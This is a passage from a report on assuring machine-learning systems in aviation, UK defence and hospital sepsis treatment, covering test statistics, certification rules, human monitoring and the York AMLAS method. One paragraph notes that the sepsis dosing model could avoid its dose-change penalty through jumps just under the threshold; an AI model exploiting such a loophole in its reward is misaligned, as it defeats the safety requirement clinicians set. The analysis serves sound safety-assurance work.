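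Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). For small *p* this is almost exactly 3/*p*, because ln 20 is 2.996. Showing that a failure rate is below one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 failure-free trials, as with the school buses in Austin, and showing that it is below one in a billion takes about 3 billion. If one failure occurs during the test, the number of trials needed rises to about 4.7/*p*.

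Certification guidance for large airliners sets limits per flight hour. The table assumes a fleet of 100 test aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year.

| Worst effect of a failure | Assurance level | Limit per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | D | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4 days |
| Major | C | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 1 year |
| Hazardous | B | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 100 years |
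| Catastrophic | A | 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 10,000 years |

The first issue of ED-324 will cover components only up to level C. The committee says it set this limit to guard against the uncertainty of a new technology, but the amount of testing required would lead to about the same limit. Showing even level C by testing alone takes a very long time, and each retraining can mean starting the tests over.

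The trials also have to be independent. A camera that takes 30 frames a second records 3,000 frames during a 100-second approach, but they all show the same runway in the same weather. For many kinds of error, those frames are closer to one trial than to 3,000.

A second component that catches the first one's errors can provide much of the required reliability. Suppose the camera system gives a badly wrong position on one approach in 1,000, and a monitor compares the position with a radio landing signal and misses one in 1,000 of those errors. If the two fail independently, a wrong position gets through on one approach in a million. The team can support each figure with about 3,000 trials, and can test the monitor by feeding it wrong positions. Testing the pair as a single unit to support the combined figure would take 3 million approaches.

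The weakest part of this calculation is the assumption that the camera and the monitor fail independently. Suppose that in one of every 100 camera errors the same cause also defeats the monitor, perhaps because both use the same faulty entry in a runway database. A wrong position then gets through about once in 90,000 approaches, 11 times as often as with independent failures. Systems engineers therefore have to look for shared sensors, data and assumptions, about which they can learn little from the number of test flights.

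If the monitor is conventional software, assurers can approve it at a higher level than the model. Existing guidance on system development allows a manufacturer to split a function whose failure would be catastrophic into independent parts, with one at level A and another at level C. In principle, a learned component could be the level C part if the level A part can prevent the catastrophe by itself. EASA and Daedalean's *CoDANN II* studies a system that detects other aircraft. The system combines a neural network with classical tracking software and monitors for inputs unlike those in the training data.

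### A runway assistant for Alicante

In many designs the monitor is a person. Stroeve and colleagues examined one such design, the Intelligent Sequence Assistant, which suggests the order in which aircraft should land and take off at Alicante airport in Spain, which has a single runway. The assistant is a Level 2A prototype for the airport's control tower and has never gone into operation.

The system uses a trained model to predict when each arriving aircraft will land and a conventional optimisation program to work out the order. Developers trained the model on about 1,000 hours of simulated traffic, including around 10,000 landings. When the order changes, the affected positions blink on the controller's display, with a short reason, such as an aircraft approaching too fast. The controller accepts the change by following it and rejects it by clearing a different aircraft. If the controller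 does nothing, the blinking stops after ten seconds and the new order stays on the display.

The NLR framework covers up to ten areas of assessment, and the team applied seven here: safety, resilience, human factors, efficiency, responsibility, accountability and liability. The assessors first agree on objectives and criteria and describe the whole system, including the people. They then list conditions that vary, such as unusual winds, shift handovers or a sudden breakdown of the assistant, and build scenarios from them. They assess each area against the scenarios, consider the results together and improve any assessment that is too uncertain to support a decision.

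In one scenario, the assistant predicts too late a landing time for an arriving aircraft and so moves a departing aircraft ahead of it. The controller, distracted by something near the runway, does not notice the change. On looking back, the controller is briefly confused, then clears the departure as the display now suggests. By then the arriving aircraft is close, and its crew has to break off the landing. An AI assurer examining the prediction error would assume an attentive controller, while a human factors specialist examining the distraction might assume a correct display. The hazard becomes clear when the error and the distraction are analysed together, along with the decision to let a change stand after ten seconds.

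| Method | Effort | What it contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Safety scanning, a structured early review | 1 day, 2 people | Warnings about complacency and undetected wrong advice |
| User requirements analysis | 5 days, 10 people | Division of tasks between controllers and the assistant |
| Task analysis | 2 days, 4 people | A step-by-step account for the hazard session |
| Hazard and operability study | 1 day, 7 people | Changes to training and the display |
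| Review against 95 human factors requirements | 1 day, 6 people | Generally good compliance, with further recommendations |
| Simulation with tower controllers | 90 days, 8 people | Results from eight sessions, and improvements to the interface |
| Responsibility, accountability and liability analysis | 1 day, 2 people | Gaps in the company's governance |

The controllers found the explanations clear and saw the assistant as an extra safety net, but some explanations came late and some advice was too cautious. At the final design stage, the team rated safety, resilience, human factors and accountability as at least tolerable. Responsibility and liability might still be unacceptable, because a controller could be liable for an incident that followed bad advice and nobody had defined the developers' responsibilities. The researchers concluded that the prototype was not ready for trials in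 a working tower. Their recommendations included training the model on real traffic, showing how certain each suggestion is, and having controllers regularly work without the assistant.

The simulations took about 90 percent of the working days in the table, but they did not test how often controllers notice wrong suggestions, which matters most for their role as monitors. Stroeve and colleagues recommend measuring this in a future simulation by introducing wrong suggestions. Without that figure, nobody can do the calculation in the previous section for the assistant and the controller together. The model's training and the controllers' trials both used simulated traffic, so an error in the simulation could have gone unnoticed.

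The paper shows how changes in one area affect the others. For example, adapting the advice to each controller's style would make the assistant more efficient, but it might increase liability and would require new studies of teamwork and training. The paper covers only one prototype and does not compare the framework with separate assessments, so it does not show that the framework finds more than they would.

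### What EASA and industry have issued

EASA's rules come in response to the EU's AI Act, which says that aviation law must take account of the Act's requirements for high-risk AI. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* described the rulemaking in September 2026, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* lists the industry documents and their dates. The table shows the position in autumn 2026.

| Document | Content | Status |
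|---|---|---|
| Concept paper, Issue 02 | EASA guidance for Levels 1 and 2 | Published March 2024, not binding |
| Notice NPA 2025-07 | Proposed general rules for Levels 1 and 2 | Published 10 November 2025; comments closed in March 2026; EASA's responses pending in September |
| Concept paper, proposed Issue 03 | Adds Level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI | Published 3 June 2026; comments closed 12 August |
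| Second notice | Would apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation | Planned for 2026, still to come in September |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Industry standard for developing learned components | Draft in late October; target 31 December 2026, moved from June |
| Reports on human factors and security for AI | Companions to ED-324 | Drafts, same target date |
| Use cases for ED-324 | Worked examples | Target 30 June 2027 |

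The AI Act's requirements for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts have also been postponed to August 2028, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The delay may ease the pressure on EASA, although the Act applies to aviation through separate aviation legislation.

Under the proposed Issue 03, EASA would allow an AI system that demonstrably makes flying safer overall to meet an assurance level one step lower than usual, though never for the most catastrophic failures, according to mefby. This proposal is likely to be controversial. The argument for it is that strict requirements can keep a useful warning system out of the cockpit, leaving pilots with no warning at all. But the benefit depends on how people use the system, and can shrink as they come to rely on it.

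The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that the label "AI" should not mean a lower level of control. It also opposes giving AI even limited authority in safety-critical operations, as Level 2B would. The association and EASA would disagree less if EASA required anyone claiming a safety benefit to measure it again in service.

The first issue of ED-324 does not cover human factors or security. Its committee assigned each subject to a subgroup that will write a separate report. In August 2025, after the draft standard had been through one ballot, the human factors subgroup had an approved charter and the security subgroup was still writing one. Judging by their titles, the reports will assess concerns rather than set objectives for developers to meet. Even if all three documents are published on the same day, the standard will have been written without the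 finished reports.

The split is reasonable because human factors and security specialists have their own committees, and the standard has already taken seven years. But a developer could meet every objective in ED-324 for the Alicante prediction model without finding out whether controllers notice its errors. Someone at the manufacturer has to take the measured error rate to the human factors team and the list of data sources to the security team, then bring their findings back to the hazard assessment. When the reports come out, the manufacturer will also need to revisit decisions made under the first issue of the standard.

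EASA covers assurance, human factors, security and ethics in one guidance document and advises authorities to consider these themes together, not as separate checklists. Its staff still divide the work by theme, however. The programme for its annual AI event lists AI assurance, human factors and ethics as separate work packages with different speakers (EASA, 2025).

### The American approach

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sat on the group that helped to draft the first notice, according to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*, and the ED-324 committee presented its draft at an FAA meeting. But the FAA has no AI Act to implement, and in 2024 it published a roadmap for AI safety assurance instead of proposing new rules. The roadmap favours working within existing aviation requirements, introducing AI gradually, starting with lower-risk uses, and relying on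 industry standards where possible.

EASA and the FAA both treat a model that is fixed after training differently from one that keeps learning in service. They differ most on how to describe the human role. EASA has a category for "human-AI teaming", in which a person and a system share a goal. In its roadmap, the FAA warns against describing AI in human terms and treats it as a tool, so that responsibility stays with people. A manufacturer that wants approval from both may have to describe the same cockpit assistant in two ways.

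The American approach makes it less likely that AI will get a separate process that existing safety teams ignore. But because it relies on industry standards, it also has their gaps. Until the human factors and security reports are published and developers know how to use them, American applicants will have to fill those gaps with older cockpit and security rules written without learned components in mind.

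### AI tools and the people who check them

AI can also affect an aircraft from off board, through the tools that engineers and inspectors use. EASA's rule of thumb is that a tool may not need qualification (formal evidence that it is fit for its task) if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output in safety-related work without such a check, the organisation should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. Software assurers already treat conventional tools similarly.

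One of EASA's use cases is software that looks for damage in X-ray images of aircraft parts. If an inspector examines every image and uses the software as a second opinion, the inspector verifies its output. If the inspector looks only at the images the software flags, nobody checks the others, and a cracked part that the software misses can go back into service. Only the second arrangement saves time, so an organisation may drift into it without deciding to. A safety manager should record which arrangement the approval is based on and periodically check that inspectors still follow it.

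"Independently" needs as much care as "fully". If an AI tool writes both a piece of code and its tests, any requirement it misreads will be wrong in both, and the code will pass. Tools that search for problems are even harder to verify. One finalist in a competition at EASA's 2026 AI event analyses aviation safety reports. To check fully that such a tool has missed no hazard, somebody would have to read every report, which is the work the tool was meant to save. Reading a sample is quicker. If a reviewer reads 300 reports chosen at random from those the tool passed over and finds no missed hazard, the 3/*p* rule gives 95 percent confidence that fewer than one in 100 contains one. That may be enough for spotting trends but too weak if the tool is the only search for a rare and deadly fault.

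Decisions like these need people from several fields, and EASA suggests that aviation authorities set up a focal point or a cross-disciplinary group. Its list of expertise covers safety, operations, certification, data, cybersecurity, law and human factors. EASA also advises authorities to ask applicants for the system's intended function, its limits, the human role, the data sources, the validation evidence and the monitoring plans before discussing detailed approval routes. One of its suggested questions is whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations, which Uber would have had trouble answering because it relied on a lone operator.

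EASA addressed this advice to regulators in Asia and the Pacific, but a manufacturer could use the same list. The Alicante hazard study took seven people one day, so meeting early takes little time. EASA does not say who should lead such a group or whether it should be able to delay a project. A manufacturer's group should have at least a shared hazard list and a leader who can send a design back, for example because it lets a new landing order stand after ten seconds of silence.

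## The UK Ministry of Defence's AI policy

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), better known as Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, applies to the armed forces and the ministry's civilian staff. It adds AI requirements to existing safety rules, whereas European aviation regulators are writing new rules and standards. The ministry had more freedom because it buys and operates its own equipment and regulates much of its own safety.

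JSP 936 covers software that recognises objects in surveillance images, AI in autonomous vehicles, and language models used in personnel work. It leaves out search engines, predictive text and office tools whose output carries little risk. It uses "must" for compulsory actions and "should" for recommended practice.

The current version, 1.1, dates from November 2024. The ministry promised to review it at least every two years, so a review was due by November 2026. In December 2025 officials asked the ministry's panel of outside ethics advisers how to strengthen its policy on responsible AI, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025). The ministry does not appear to have published a revised edition.

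### Adding to the rules that exist

The policy's central idea, in paragraph 205, is that teams should keep using traditional assurance methods. The policy adds "an overlay of requirements that address the novel aspects of AI applications". According to the cover note, organisations should adapt their existing governance and assurance and avoid unnecessary duplicate processes. Most of the work therefore stays with the people who already do it, and they follow the documents they already use.

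| Discipline | Existing authority | How it fits AI, according to JSP 936 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety management system | JSP 815 | Applies in full; teams may need to collect evidence from the earliest stages |
| System safety | Defence Standard 00-056 | Relevant to many AI systems, because AI always works inside something larger |
| Functional safety and software assurance | Defence Standard 00-055 | The main software standard; covers machine learning but no other kind of AI |
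| Human factors | JSP 912 and Defence Standard 00-251 | JSP 912 is mandatory for military equipment, but neither document specifically addresses AI |

The published list of related policies has no entry specifically for systems engineering, though the ministry removed references to some internal documents before publication.

The gap in human factors guidance is acknowledged in a footnote, and JSP 936 partly fills it with a chapter on human-AI teams. For example, developers must involve users in testing, including after they retrain a model, and training should prepare people for situations where they have to fall back on other ways of working. But neither of the documents the policy relies on gives an AI-specific method for measuring a supervisor's attention to a learned system.

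An overlay has advantages because staff know the process, a project has one safety case, and an AI team cannot avoid the safety manager by following a separate procedure. But the overlay inherits any weakness in the documents it builds on, as the human factors entry shows.

The policy also limits when teams can use the overlay. It defines "assurance risk" as the risk that the assurance process itself is inadequate because requirements are imprecise, tracing is weak or the system is too complex. Where that risk is too high, teams must not adopt AI. The cover note calls the policy an aiming point because many of the supporting tools were still in development. An organisation that cannot yet meet a requirement should understand the risk and plan how to comply.

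### Too few images of the night

An invented example shows how the overlay should work. The Army wants driverless supply lorries for a large base's roads, and a neural network detects people in the lorries' camera images. The developers have 40,000 training images, but only 400 show night scenes. The hazard is a lorry driving towards a person it has not detected, and the shortage of night images is a cause.

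Ordinary testing could easily miss this. Suppose the network fails to detect 1 person in 100 by day and 1 in 8 at night. If night scenes make up 1 percent of the test images, as they do of the training images, the overall miss rate is 1.1 percent, barely worse than the daytime rate. But if the lorries make 60 percent of their trips in the dark, the network will miss about 8 percent of people. Paragraph 159 recommends that test images split from a dataset have the same characteristics as the whole, and this misleading test would satisfy it. Two other paragraphs offer some protection, as one recommends collecting the final test data separately where possible and the other requires testing across the whole operational design domain.

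Paragraph 141 requires a hazard analysis that covers failures in the data. An AI specialist doing this analysis would compare the number of images for each lighting condition with the hours the Army plans to drive in it, and would find the shortage of images before any testing.

The AI team might then want to collect more night images without reporting the hazard. Paragraph 142 rules that out, because any new hazard must go back to the system-level safety process as a derived requirement. The people responsible for the whole lorry might add a thermal camera or ban driving in the dark. The ban would be cheap, but it would limit driving to about eight hours a day in a British December.

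Suppose they instead choose a remote supervisor, who watches video from four lorries after dark and can stop any of them. Paragraph 125 then requires an analysis of function allocation in every mode of operation, to ensure that there is no accountability gap. The policy explains that this means people remain accountable for, and in control of, the system's effects. Naming the supervisor in a document is enough to make them accountable, but their control depends on what they can see and do. In this case they have the same dark picture as the network. If they take three seconds to notice someone and press the button, a lorry travelling at 30 km/h covers 25 metres before it begins to brake.

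Alex Blanchard of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute told the ethics panel that a wrong output from a decision-support system does harm only if a person accepts and acts on it. Designers should therefore check whether users can challenge, correct or disregard the output. The lorry supervisor has a harder task, because when the system misses a person there is no output to challenge. Both need enough time to notice an error. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (War on the Rocks, 2026) cites reports that Israeli officers in Gaza spent 20 seconds reviewing a target identified by an algorithm.

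Paragraph 191 requires the team to analyse the AI's safety risks and include them in the wider safety case. For the lorries, the case would need to include the derived requirement, the trials with supervisors and the network's results at night. By the 3/*p* rule, 40 night scenes without a miss in the final test would show only that the night-time miss rate is below about 7.5 percent.

Monitoring then continues in service. Paragraph 179 requires checks that the system stays within its operational design domain, which the Army could do by logging light levels and driving hours. Paragraph 180 requires checks on performance. These are harder because the lorry has no record of the people it fails to detect, so the unit needs another source of evidence, such as the supervisor's emergency stops or a sample of recorded video. If the developers retrain the network on new night images, they must also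 repeat the daytime tests.

The written chain is complete, but none of these paragraphs names the person who must act. For example, they state that "a hazard analysis must be undertaken" and that new hazards "must be passed back up". The ministry explains that its organisations are too varied for one set of roles, and leaves each to assign its own. A project could therefore copy the requirements into its plan without naming a person for each one, satisfy every reviewer, and still have nobody to report the night-time problem from the AI team to the safety team.

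### Senior officers, duty holders and ethics managers

The Responsible AI Senior Officer must make sure that those roles exist. Each of the ministry's main organisations must appoint one, and the UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) lists 17 organisations that have, including the Army and the UK Hydrographic Office. The officer must also make sure that all of the organisation's AI projects have suitable assurance. When a system moves from developers to users, the officer on the receiving side must understand and accept the risk of using it.

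Each year, every organisation's executive board must also send the second permanent under-secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, a statement of AI ethical assurance with evidence that an auditor could check. Because the board signs for the whole organisation, its statement could be accurate about procedures but contain little information about any one system.

The officers do not develop, test or certify AI and, unlike clinical safety officers in English hospitals, are not responsible for assuring individual systems. The duty holder, the senior person who answers for the safety of a particular activity, remains responsible for the risk to life. For the lorries, the duty holder would decide whether the remaining risk to people on the base is acceptable, and the senior AI officer would ask whether the Army had a sound process for reaching that decision. Each could reasonably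 think that the other had checked the supervisor's workload, so the two need to talk.

According to JSP 936, its second part would give more detail on the officers' duties. *Supporting Resources*, a web page that accompanies a set of discussion cards on military AI ethics, describes part 2 as a toolkit for assessing ethical risk that is not available to the public. Suppliers have to ask their contacts in the ministry for it.

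Who approves a project depends on its ethical risk rating. The organisation itself can approve minor and moderate risks. Major risks go to a defence-wide body, and severe or critical ones go to the second permanent under-secretary or, by exception, to ministers. A separate paragraph requires projects of "medium or high risk" to inform the senior AI officer, but those terms are not on the five-step scale, so project managers have to guess which ratings trigger the requirement.

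The rating is based on residual risk, which is the risk that remains if the controls are in place and work as intended. One of the lorries' controls is the remote supervisor. If the project team assumes that supervisors reliably spot people in the dark, the rating might fall from severe to moderate, and the Army could approve the lorries itself. If a simulator trial showed that supervisors miss half of those people, the project would need approval from the top of the ministry. As with controllability in cars, the rating depends on a prediction of how people will perform, which human factors specialists need to make before anyone sets the rating.

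Large projects, and those with significant ethical risk, should also have an ethics manager and an independent means of checking the ethics work. The ethics manager can hold another job, and the policy suggests that a safety or quality manager may be most suitable if they can demonstrate competence and independence.

There are good reasons to combine the jobs. One manager would keep a single list of problems instead of two and attend one set of design reviews. Many problems belong on both lists anyway. For example, if the lorries' network missed dark-skinned people more often at night, that would be both a safety hazard and discrimination, with the same remedy. There are also too few qualified people to fill every post separately.

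The case against having one manager handle both safety and ethics is strongest for weapons. Safety managers usually work to prevent harm, but a weapon is meant to cause it, and JSP 936 distinguishes harmful effects from intended military ones. Experience in preventing accidents does not prepare someone to judge whether a targeting system's errors fall unfairly on civilians. A single manager can also make the same mistaken assumption in both the safety case and the ethics assessment, such as that a supervisor will be attentive.

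Combining safety with ethics is much less risky than combining safety with operations, as Uber did, because neither a safety manager nor an ethics manager has to deliver the system on time. It would be reasonable to give both jobs to one person for the lorries and to different people for a weapon. In either case, the independent check should come from someone who does not report to the manager being checked.

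### The first year, and the pressure for speed

*Laying the Groundwork* summarises the senior officers' first statements, made less than a year after the policy came out, and calls the ministry's work on responsible AI "formative". Over half of the organisations had introduced AI ethics guidance and training. Several had added the policy's requirements to their existing assurance processes, as intended. A minority were not yet using AI.

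In all of the statements, the greatest difficulty was a shortage of suitably qualified and experienced staff. Some officers relied on technical experts who helped alongside their main jobs, which worked for a few projects but will not work for many. The officers also asked for more consistent contract terms, without which organisations risk duplicating each other's work with suppliers. The ministry had tried to prevent duplication between AI assurance and the older disciplines, but this duplication would be between organisations solving the same problem.

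The first progress report credits the officers' progress to expertise in cyber security, law, ethics, and science and technology, and it praises project teams that combine cyber, data, legal, ethical, commercial and AI specialists. Neither list includes safety engineers or human factors specialists. They may have been involved anyway, but the policy depends on AI teams passing hazards to safety engineers, and the report gives little sign of whether this happens.

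The Defence AI Centre, which gives technical guidance inside the ministry, has produced an *AI Practitioner's Handbook* to make the policy easier to follow. Whittaker describes it in *AI and Defence*, written for the law firm Burges Salmon. The handbook sets out the recommended activities, the evidence and the routes for escalating a problem from a development team to a senior AI officer, and so names some of the roles that JSP 936 leaves unnamed. It also recommends that business, technical and user groups be represented, so that both operational and technical people test a system. Its section on law, ethics and governance was unfinished when Whittaker wrote.

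The handbook provides templates for model cards, which are short documents on a model's purpose, performance and limits, and for system cards, which are meant to be a "single source of truth" on system-level risks. The lorry's safety engineers will already have a hazard list for the same purpose under Defence Standard 00-056. Unless the system card draws on that list or points to it, the overlay will create the duplication its cover note warned against, and the project will have two records of its risks that may diverge if staff update only one.

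*Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), by the Washington research centre CSIS, finds that the ministry has not yet turned JSP 936's requirement to monitor performance "at an appropriate rate" into contract terms. The ministry's standard conditions on intellectual property also predate training data and model weights (the adjustable values in a trained network). The Army might discover the night-time problem in service and have no right to the data it needs to correct it. CSIS adds that the ministry's new AI Model Arena tests models under realistic conditions before purchase but has no defined route for passing its results to the people who later monitor the models.

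Ministers also want AI sooner. Since April 2026, software and AI have gone through a purchasing route intended to take three months, whereas contracts worth more than £20 million used to take an average of 6.5 years to award. Three months leaves little time for human factors work to shape the contract, since the simulations with controllers at Alicante took 90 days. In June 2026 the UK government set up a taskforce to deliver AI to the armed forces quickly, with exemptions from standard financial and procedural controls (*New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline*). An overlay works only while the processes under it remain in force. Under paragraph 142, the AI team passes its hazards to the system-level safety process, so if an exemption ever removed that process, no one would be there to receive them.

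In 2026, Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow examined how practical the policy is and identified eight areas of difficulty, including the adequacy of evidence and the interaction between people and AI. According to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, they concluded that the policy is a sound foundation but needs better methods, guidance and organisational skills. The ethics panel wanted the ministry to explain what "AI assurance" and "responsible AI" mean, and to address agentic AI, which carries out tasks with little supervision. It also wanted clear ways for people to disagree with a machine.

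### American and European alternatives

A proposal for the US Department of Defense, *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), puts AI assurance in a separate document. Like a safety case, the framework is built on claims about the system that evidence must support. A programme prepares for assurance, establishes it, and then maintains it in service. It must write an assurance plan that sets out how it will maintain confidence in the system throughout the system's life. The paper argues that clear, consistent requirements speed up adoption, because uncertainty about testing and assurance has slowed it.

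Such a plan would remedy the main defect of JSP 936, because somebody would have to write down at the start who checks the night-time performance and when. But it would also create a second argument beside the safety case. An AI team cannot by itself support the claim that the lorries are safe at night, because that depends on the supervisor and the brakes as well as the network. The simplest solution would be to make the AI assurance plan part of the safety case, with the same owner.

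The American rules on the human role are weaker than the British ones. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) tests the Pentagon's pathway for buying software against an imagined AI targeting programme. The pathway covers AI testing explicitly but human oversight only partly. Despite extensive general guidance on responsible AI, the pathway requires no planning document or review covering who supervises the system and how they can override it. JSP 936 makes the analysis of function allocation compulsory, so a British programme could not properly skip the question, even if its specialists lack an AI-specific method for answering it.

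The European Defence Agency's working group on trustworthy AI may offer some help with methods, as it has produced a separate annex on human factors alongside the agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025). Britain is not a member of the agency, but JSP 936 requires organisations developing AI to review the latest government and commercial guidance and to consider using it even where it is optional. A project could therefore adopt suitable human factors guidance from elsewhere without waiting for the ministry to revise Defence Standard 00-251.

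## AI for sepsis treatment in hospitals

The Ministry of Defence requires its AI teams to report new hazards back to the system safety team, but lets each project decide how. A few years earlier, researchers at the University of York worked through that exchange in detail for a program that recommends drug doses for sepsis. The program is a research prototype that they tested only on old patient records.

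In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors give fluids into a vein and, if blood pressure stays too low, add vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. More than 40 percent of patients with septic shock, the severe form that needs vasopressors, die in hospital, according to *Artificial intelligence in health care*. Doctors still disagree about how to balance the two treatments. This disagreement attracts machine learning researchers, but it also means nobody has a list of correct doses to test a model against.

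### How the model learned

York's model uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to choose actions that lead to a high total score, called the reward. Such programs often learn by trial and error, which would be unethical with patients, so this one learned from a public database of American intensive care records. At each step, it recommends one of 25 actions, which combine five levels of fluid with five of vasopressor, based on the patient's measurements. The model gained 15 points if a patient was alive after 90 days and lost 15 if the patient had died. Smaller rewards along the way depended on an organ failure score and on lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen.

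For each patient state *s* and action *a*, the network estimates *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total reward to expect from taking that action next. Training moves each estimate towards *r* + *γ* max *Q*(*s′*, *a′*), which is the reward just received plus the highest estimated value in the patient's next state, discounted by *γ*. The model then recommends the action with the highest *Q*. This calculation does not favour gradual dose changes. Doctors know that sudden changes are dangerous and rarely make them, so the records contain few examples from which a model could learn this.

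### Three layers

McDermid and Jia (2020) observed in *Safety of Artificial Intelligence* that AI researchers and safety engineers both hold events on "AI safety" but mostly attend their own. They proposed a three-layer model, which they call a sandwich because the AI work sits between two established kinds of safety work.

| Layer | Who works in it | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| System safety and functional safety | Safety engineers and clinicians | Hazards and derived safety requirements, down to the AI layer |
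| AI and machine-learning safety | Machine learning specialists | Evidence that the model meets the requirements, up to the safety case |
| Safety-critical software engineering | Software safety specialists | Coding rules and analysis tools for the AI layer, and evidence on the code for the safety case |

The top two layers work in a loop because AI teams may rebuild a model daily, and each version can reveal a new problem. McDermid and Jia identified one possible cause of a dangerous dose recommendation at each layer. The safety engineers might have missed a hazard, the AI team might have trained the model badly, or the code might contain a defect such as a division by zero.

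For the bottom layer, they ran an automatic checker on the program's code. They proposed treating the requirement as met if the checker reported no errors and someone had decided which of its less serious warnings were acceptable.

McDermid and Jia doubt that ISO 26262's practice of ranking conventional methods by safety level will carry over to machine learning. Nobody has shown which machine learning methods reduce risk more than others, so there is no obvious way to rank them.

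### From a sudden dose change to a new model

Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021) give the fullest account of the sepsis work in *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment*. They began with the clinical workflow. A doctor first decides on a dose, then looks at the model's recommendation and makes the final decision, and a nurse gives the drug. Most advisory systems show their advice first, but the York team reversed the order so that a later trial could measure how much the model changes doctors' minds and whether doctors defer to it too readily.

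Two safety engineers, an intensive care consultant and two machine learning engineers then analysed the workflow. They used SHARD, which applies guidewords (omission, commission, early, late, incorrect) to each step to identify what could go wrong. For vasopressors they found six hazards, including no drug, the wrong drug, a delay and a sudden change between two consecutive doses. A sharp rise in dose can cause heart rhythm problems or a stroke, and a sharp fall can starve the organs of blood. The body clears a common vasopressor within minutes, so a change in its dose takes effect quickly.

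The team listed 19 possible causes of a sudden change in dose, including a kinked line, a nurse's miscalculation, test results from the wrong patient and a doctor who accepts bad advice from the model. Five concern the model's design and training, and the team wrote requirements for the learning team to address them. The main requirement was that sudden changes in the recommended dose "shall be close to clinician practice". The others covered the model's inputs, reward and settings, the penalties used in training, and the choice of patients.

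The team defined a sudden change as more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute in one step, which is roughly a jump between no drug and the highest level. They checked an existing model design against the requirement, and it did far worse than doctors. The learning team then added the change since the previous dose to the model's inputs, so that it could account for jumps. They also added a penalty to its training, *λ* max(|*V*| − 0.75, 0), where *V* is the recommended dose minus the previous one and *λ* sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is zero for any change up to 0.75 and grows with the excess.

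| Source of the doses | Patients with at least one sudden change, out of 2,160 |
|---|---|
| Doctors, as recorded | 60 (3%) |
| Original model | 756 (35%) |
| Modified model | 170 (8%) |

The change removed more than three-quarters of the sudden jumps. Jia and colleagues judged the requirement met, although the rate was still nearly three times the doctors' rate. They could do so because the requirement used the phrase "close to" without setting a number. They also measured the improvement on the same 2,160 patients whose records had revealed the problem, so it may look somewhat better than it would on new patients.

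The 0.75 threshold also misses a large dose change. The typical dose is 0.04 at the second-lowest vasopressor level and 0.786 at the highest, a difference of 0.746. A model could therefore avoid the penalty by recommending the second-lowest level and then the highest, and a count of changes above 0.75 would not include that jump.

The modified model would depend on doctors to catch its remaining errors. If doctors added no sudden changes of their own, they would have to reject 110 of the model's 170 to bring the rate down to what it was without the model. Jia and colleagues count the model's interpretability as one of the safeguards that would help doctors do this. To demonstrate that interpretability, they trained a simpler model to show which measurements mattered most. But the simpler model explains only whether to give a vasopressor, not how much, so it would not help a doctor question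 a sudden change in the dose.

### AMLAS, stage by stage

York's general method for this kind of work is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). The original *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) makes the system's safety requirements a necessary input, so a team cannot begin until someone has analysed the hazards of the whole system. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) sets out the six stages of AMLAS using the stop-sign detector described earlier. The last column of the table applies the stages to the sepsis model.

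| Stage | What the team does | For the sepsis model |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Decides which system safety requirements the model must meet, given its role and setting | Take on sudden changes in recommended doses; leave kinked lines to the pump's alarm |
| 2. Requirements | Turns these into measurable targets for performance and robustness | Set a maximum share of patients with a sudden change, including patients with unusual readings |
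| 3. Data | Defines and collects relevant, complete, accurate and balanced data | Use patients like those the hospital treats |
| 4. Learning | Trains candidate models, records the reasons for each choice and selects one | Add the dose change to the inputs and the penalty to the training |
| 5. Verification | Tests the model on data that the developers have not used, weighted towards hard cases | Test on patients whose blood pressure swings widely |
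| 6. Deployment | Tests the model on the real equipment, records assumptions and plans monitoring | Connect it to the hospital's records and count sudden changes in service |

Each stage produces part of a safety case for the model, and a problem at one stage can require the team to return to another. Stage 2 would have required the York team to define "close to" numerically, and stage 5 would have required them to use data from new patients for the final test.

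The AMLAS template for the stage 1 argument includes the assumption that the system safety process identified the right requirements. The team states this assumption but does not test it. If York's consultant had not known that sudden changes are dangerous, a machine learning team could have completed all six stages with the original model and produced a convincing safety case for it.

Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that AMLAS needs to be combined with guidance on the wider system. They also report that when a decision aid for diagnosing prostate cancer, assured with AMLAS, went into clinical use, its users encountered a hazard that the designers had not listed. The software correctly found cancer but marked too little of the tissue, and the team had to return to the hazard analysis. For safety engineers to learn of such hazards from the clinic, hospitals must report results that are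 partly correct but still misleading.

AMLAS mainly suits supervised learning, where each training example has a right answer. The researchers list reinforcement learning among the areas where AMLAS needs more work, though another team had already tried AMLAS on a sepsis system.

### The AI Clinician

Researchers at Imperial College London developed the AI Clinician, which also recommends fluids and vasopressors. They trained it on data from 17,083 patients, according to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*. It divides each patient's stay into four-hour blocks, assigns the patient to one of 750 states in each block and suggests doses. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) reports a joint safety assessment of the system by the Imperial and York researchers.

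Clinicians defined four hazardous decisions, and the team counted how often doctors had made them in 984,269 recorded decision points.

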